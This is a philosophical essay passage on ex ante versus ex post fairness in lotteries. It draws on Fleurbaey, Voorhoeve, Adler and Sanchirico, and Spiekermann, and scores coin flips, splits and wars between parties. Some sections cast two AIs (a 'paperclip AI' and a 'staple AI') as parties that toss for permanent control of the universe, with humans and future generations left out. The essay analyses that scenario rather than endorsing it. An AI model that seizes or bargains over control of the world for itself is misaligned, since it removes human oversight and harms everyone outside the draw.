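To separate them, an evaluator has to assess each outcome before averaging over the coin flip. The last column shows the result of averaging the square roots of the two utilities in each outcome, squaring that average, and then taking the expectation. For utilities of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so a world in which one party has everything is only as good as one in which both have 0.25. Economists call that figure the *equally distributed equivalent*. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) proposes ranking risky choices by the expected value of this equivalent. Other functions could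 replace the square root, and a more sharply curved one would penalize inequality more.

Without the squaring, the three scores would be 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, so the shared coin flip would rank below a sure half each. But neither arrangement can produce inequality, and both parties are indifferent between them. Fleurbaey sees no reason for an evaluator to be more cautious than the parties themselves when they all win or lose together.

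### Why judge by results?

Fleurbaey begins with an example in which climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Nobody's expected well-being falls, because each person might gain, but in both cases the final distribution is much worse than without the change. Someone who looked only at expected well-being would have to call the change harmless while knowing for certain that its result would be bad.

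The same reasoning applies to a coin flip for control. As in Fleurbaey's example of the covered name, an impartial evaluator doesn't need to know who will win, so the evaluator can work out before the toss what a fully informed observer would think of the result, and has no good reason to disagree. With the shared flip, nobody can predict the informed observer's verdict, because the result will be either very good or very bad for both parties. In that case, Fleurbaey defers to the parties' own expectations.

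Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, make the argument with two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both of them a medicine that leaves each with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. Or she can give them a medicine that fully cures one, chosen by chance, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65. The second medicine is better for each boy in expectation, at 0.825. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if Teresa would refuse to give one named boy full sight at this cost to the other, she should also refuse when she doesn't know which boy will be cured. She couldn't defend the gamble to the loser by saying that a guardian with his interests at heart would have accepted it, because a better guardian would have known the outcome and objected.

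The strength of this argument depends on how bad the inequality is. The gamble between Adam and Bill is worth 0.816 by the square-root measure, slightly more than the sure 0.8, so an evaluator that concerned about equality would take it. In a draw for control, the gap between winner and loser is as wide as it can be, and an even split is twice as good as the draw by the same measure.

### When everyone prefers the gamble

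Judging by results can mean overruling a choice that everybody wants. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, imagine Janet and John, who are equally well off. One policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, with even chances, and the other gives 400 units to each for certain. Both prefer the gamble, since it is worth 450 to each in expectation. A policymaker who judges by results may still choose the sure 400, because the gamble always leaves one of them 900 units ahead. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every measure that values equality, if applied to results, will sometimes conflict with what is better for everyone in expectation. They accept this and favor the ex post view, which judges by results.

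Merging parties could face the same conflict. Suppose dividing the universe is so wasteful that a split is worth 0.3 to each party. Both would prefer a coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each, but the split has the higher ex post score, at 0.3 compared with 0.25 for the coin toss.

Economists already distrust agreements in which each side expects to win, such as a duel between two overconfident gentlemen. The ex post view goes further and objects to the toss even though these parties agree on the odds and have them right. Fleurbaey argues that they want the toss only because neither knows the result. If they knew it, the loser would want the split, so an evaluator who chooses the split follows the informed preference of whoever will end up worse off.

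The method has another problem, which Fleurbaey admits is harder to explain away. Suppose Ann can exchange a sure 2 for an even chance of 4 or 0, and considers the two equally good. Bob has 2 whatever she does. By the square-root measure, Ann's gamble lowers the value of the whole prospect from 2 to about 1.71, only because Bob is there to be compared with her. In real life, the people whose position is certain are the dead, so whether the living should take a risk could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Leaving the dead out avoids this, but then the evaluation of a plan can change as people die. Fleurbaey shows that if an evaluator ignores bystanders like Bob and also never favors a prospect that is sure to turn out worse, the only rule left is essentially a weighted sum of utilities, which gives no weight to equality.

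### What defenders of the draw can answer

One defense of the draw is that people have a right to take risks and live with the consequences. In 2006, Fleurbaey acknowledged that his own case had not addressed this argument. He and Voorhoeve later gave two replies to a version based on autonomy. The first is that it isn't clear that following a person's uninformed wishes promotes their autonomy. The second is that autonomy covers only choices the person has a right to make. Teresa owns the medicine, so she doesn't violate the autonomy of two adult patients by refusing to gamble with it.

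The second reply helps the defenders when the parties own what they are staking. Two AIs that had honestly acquired their factories would not need an egalitarian's approval to toss a coin for them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also make an exception for someone acting as the agent of both parties, who may have good reason to do what both prefer. A mediator hired to arrange the merger could therefore carry out the toss in good conscience. But a government deciding whether to allow it would have to consider everyone the merger affects.

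Defenders can also object that the ex post score leaves out the fair chance. The score is 0.25 whether the odds are 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, and it is still 0.25 if someone hands control to one side. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by describing results more fully. An evaluator who judges by results can then treat "Bill lost after an even chance" as less unfair than "Bill lost and never had a chance". Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) pursue the same idea in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*. But to make the toss as good as an even split, the fair chance would have to double the score, from 0.25 to 0.5.

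Mongin and Pivato describe a compromise that gives fair chances some weight without making them decisive. The evaluator uses several sets of weights, which differ in how much they count each party after heads and after tails, and judges each prospect by the set that gives it the lowest score. In their example, an outright gift to one side scores 0.3, a fair toss for the prize scores 0.4, and both a sure half each and a shared toss score 0.5. This ranking matches many people's intuitions, but such mixtures can have the faults of both approaches, including overruling everyone. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) compares rules that adjust each person's expected utility with rules like Fleurbaey's that score each result. It shows that if there are at least three people and some mild conditions hold, only the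 utilitarian sum belongs to both families.

Other critics dispute the idea of a final result. Mongin and Pivato report an argument that what looks like an outcome is another gamble when described in more detail. For example, if the paperclip AI wins control, its successor may still have a 10% chance of missing its target. An evaluator who keeps adding detail might keep changing their mind. The argument has less force for the losing side of this draw, because a party that gets nothing will still have nothing however detailed the description.

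*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a similar problem for the defenders' principle that we should choose what is better for everyone in expectation. Whether an option is better for everyone can depend on how we refer to people. If we call the parties "paperclip AI" and "staple AI", each expects 0.5 from the toss, more than the 0.3 from a wasteful split. If we call them "winner" and "loser", one expects 1 and the other 0. The paper favors a cautious reading, on which an option must be better for everyone under every suitable way of referring to them. If "the loser" is a suitable description, the toss is not better for everyone, so the principle doesn't require it.

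### Equality with and without a price

Parties with linear utilities lose nothing in expectation by dividing the universe, so they have no expected loss to weigh against the ex post objection, which grows stronger as more parties join. With n equal parties, a lottery has an ex post score of 1/n² and an even split has a score of 1/n, so for ten parties the split scores ten times as high. Two parties of unequal strength can score nearly as well as two equal ones. If one has a 65% claim and the other 35%, dividing the resources in that proportion scores 0.49, while a lottery at the same odds scores 0.25. If ten parties keep the lottery but guarantee each loser 5% of the resources, the score rises from 0.01 to about 0.08.

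The paperclip and staple AIs have no such option. An even split makes both of them fail, so its ex post score is 0. The toss scores 0.25, or about 0.22 if the successor has a 10% or 11% chance of failing. The war scores 0.175, since it ruins both sides 30% of the time and otherwise also leaves a single winner. An evaluator would therefore recommend the toss under either the square-root measure or the most egalitarian rule that Fleurbaey considers. That rule ranks options by the expected position of whoever ends up worst off, which is 0 under both the toss and the even split, and breaks ties by the expected position of whoever ends up better off. Only somebody who cared about the gap between the parties, and not about how well either did, would prefer the even split, in which both fail.

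Even here, whether a lottery is better than a split depends on whose utility has the threshold. An AI that wants only staples may have no use for 40% of the universe. But if the parties were two governments, each with a grand project that needed 60%, their citizens could live very well on 40%. A split would ruin both projects but give both populations good lives, so the lottery would be better only if the projects mattered more than the people.

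Researchers on fair division have looked for procedures that are fair both before and after the draw. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) summarizes work that combines exact fairness in expectation with a weaker guarantee about every result. One such guarantee is that nobody would envy another person's share if a single item were removed from it. This keeps the shares close to equal when there are billions of galaxies to divide, but it guarantees nothing when there is a single prize, because removing the prize from the winner's share leaves nothing to envy. This kind of protection is therefore available only if the parties describe what they are drawing for as galaxies rather than as control.

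### What can anyone say to the losers?

Spiekermann thinks a lottery should help reconcile losers to the result, so he wants them to hear that they could easily have won. He thinks they are owed a reason that is still true after they have lost, but he doesn't give them a veto merely for losing, which would rule out almost any risky policy.

Spiekermann tests this on an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyzes one leg of every child. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick defends the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. Opponents answer that about a thousand children are almost certain to die for the benefit of the rest. Spiekermann remarks that such examples may be convenient for Frick's side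 because "Dead losers do not ask for reasons!" He changes the example so that the unlucky children survive in constant pain and can ask why anyone took the risk.

In a merger between AIs, the losing AI also shuts down before anybody learns the result, so nobody has to justify the outcome to it. But if it represented a country or a movement, its supporters would live on under the winner. Right after a fair draw, someone could truthfully tell them that their side could easily have won.

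That answer may become less convincing the longer the successor rules. Spiekermann describes two 50-year-olds who compete for some good, and an official who decides between them by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. Their chances were equal when the numbers were drawn. But with a different number, the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person, so telling the loser "you could easily have won" sounds hollow. People who have lived for decades under a successor seem to be in the same position, because the longer its rule has shaped their lives, the less they resemble the people they would have been if they had won.

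The loser of a permanent draw also lacks the usual consolation of another chance. If two equal parties drew again at the start of each of ten terms, a given party would have about a 0.1% chance of never governing, compared with 50% under a single permanent draw. The loser cannot prepare for a comeback either, because it has given up everything it owned.

Societies accept some unequal results of fair draws. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that democracies usually insist on treating similar people alike ex post, but that randomized medical trials are an exception. Doctors may assign patients to different treatments by chance if they don't yet know which is better. The inequality helps them learn which treatment works, and they can then give it to everyone. A permanent draw for control might also show which values were better to live under, but nobody could then switch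 to them.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that once a person has lost, having had a chance to win does nothing for their well-being, but it remains true that they had it. A loser who freely accepted the draw when no fairer option was available therefore has a lasting reason to accept the result. That reason is much weaker if an even split was possible without loss to anyone, because a chance of winning is then a poor justification for making anyone lose everything.

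### People without a ticket

None of these answers works for people who were never in the draw. If two landlords toss a coin for a building they own jointly, and the winner may evict everyone, the tenants will hardly care that both landlords had an even chance. Similarly, a draw among AIs or rulers can be Pareto optimal for the participants while leaving out everyone else's interests.

To see how much the exclusion matters, suppose 100 people have linear utilities, and two of them are rulers who hold all the power. These are the ex post scores, counting everybody:

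| Arrangement | Ex post score |
|---|---|
| The two rulers draw lots for everything | 0.0001 |
| The two rulers split everything | 0.0002 |
| All 100 people draw lots for everything | 0.0001 |
| All 100 people get equal shares | 0.01 |

Replacing the rulers' lottery with a split between them doubles the score, but sharing with the other 98 people as well multiplies it by 100. So a critic who persuaded the rulers only to split the universe between themselves would remove very little of the inequality. Giving everyone a ticket makes the chances equal and removes Spiekermann's objection that some people could never have won, but 99 people still end up with nothing.

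People not yet born can't take part in the lottery, and the usual answer to losers, that they could have won, is false for them. Spiekermann requires that the same person could have won, and uses lotteries based on dates of conception to show how this can fail. A child conceived on another day would almost certainly have come from a different sperm and been somebody else. A draw for control of the world would change who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed if the other side had won, so they could not have lived under the other successor. They also usually can't complain that the result made them worse off, since the alternative was never to exist, so their complaint has to be about the lives they actually have.

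Fleurbaey's model is meant to cover future generations, but it assumes a fixed list of people, so we can't use it to compare worlds with different inhabitants. The shared coin flip is as good as a sure half each only if losing harms nobody outside the bet, including future people. Fleurbaey noted in 2006 that the death of a whole population can also prevent its descendants from being born. If "both lose" meant extinction, the sure half could be far better, even though both parties were indifferent between it and the coin flip.

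The parties could offer people not yet born a promise that holds whoever wins the lottery, such as resources that each generation may use as it chooses. Such a promise doesn't depend on which people exist or on what chance they had. But those people can't bargain for it, so the deal will include it only if one of the parties cares about them or someone else has the power to insist on it.
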